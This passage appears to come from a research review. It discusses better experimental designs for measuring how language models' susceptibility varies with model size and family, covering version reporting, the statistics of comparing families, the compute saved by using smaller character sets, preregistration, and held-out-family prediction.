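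A model's name doesn't always identify the version tested. "Mistral 7B" refers to several releases, and a company can update a commercial model without changing its name. A result is easier to check if the researchers give the exact version and the date of the test.

Different papers also often use the same models. Llama 3.1 8B appears in at least eight of the studies discussed in earlier sections. Those studies provide independent evidence about methods, but their results for this model cover only one size and one developer.

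### Better designs

Comparing variants of one model that differ only in post-training, or only in architecture, can establish whether that difference affects susceptibility in that model. Repeating the comparison with base models from several developers would show whether the effect is general.

The number of model families matters most when testing whether size affects susceptibility. Suppose each family has one small and one large model. If size had no effect, the larger model would be more susceptible in all of five families 1 time in 32. With eight families, the result would still be unlikely by chance if one family were an exception, since the larger model would be more susceptible in at least seven only 9 times in 256, or 3.5%. Testing several sizes per family would also show whether susceptibility rises steadily with size or levels off.

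Researchers could test more models without using more computing time if they used fewer characters. Bernardelle and colleagues' seven models needed about 307 hours of graphics-processor time for each pass through the 200,000 characters. A pass through 2,000 characters would take about three hours, leaving time to test many more models. Researchers would still need a larger set to measure coverage, because rare characters account for much of it, but not to measure average shifts. They could use some of the saved time to test more questionnaires, languages and target subjects, and then estimate how much the results vary across each.

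Preregistration, as in the study by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, would prevent researchers from choosing among measures after seeing the results. For a study of model size, the plan should specify the measure of susceptibility, the expected direction of the effect, how to treat refusals, and which models count as related. It should also set rules for outliers, since leaving out Gemma 2 or Gemma 3 1B changes some results considerably.

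Predicting results for unseen models is a stricter test of generalisation. *Computational Typology* compares its statistical models partly by how well they predict a language left out of the data. Researchers could similarly leave out a whole model family, estimate the effects of size and training from the other families, and publish a prediction for the omitted family before testing it.
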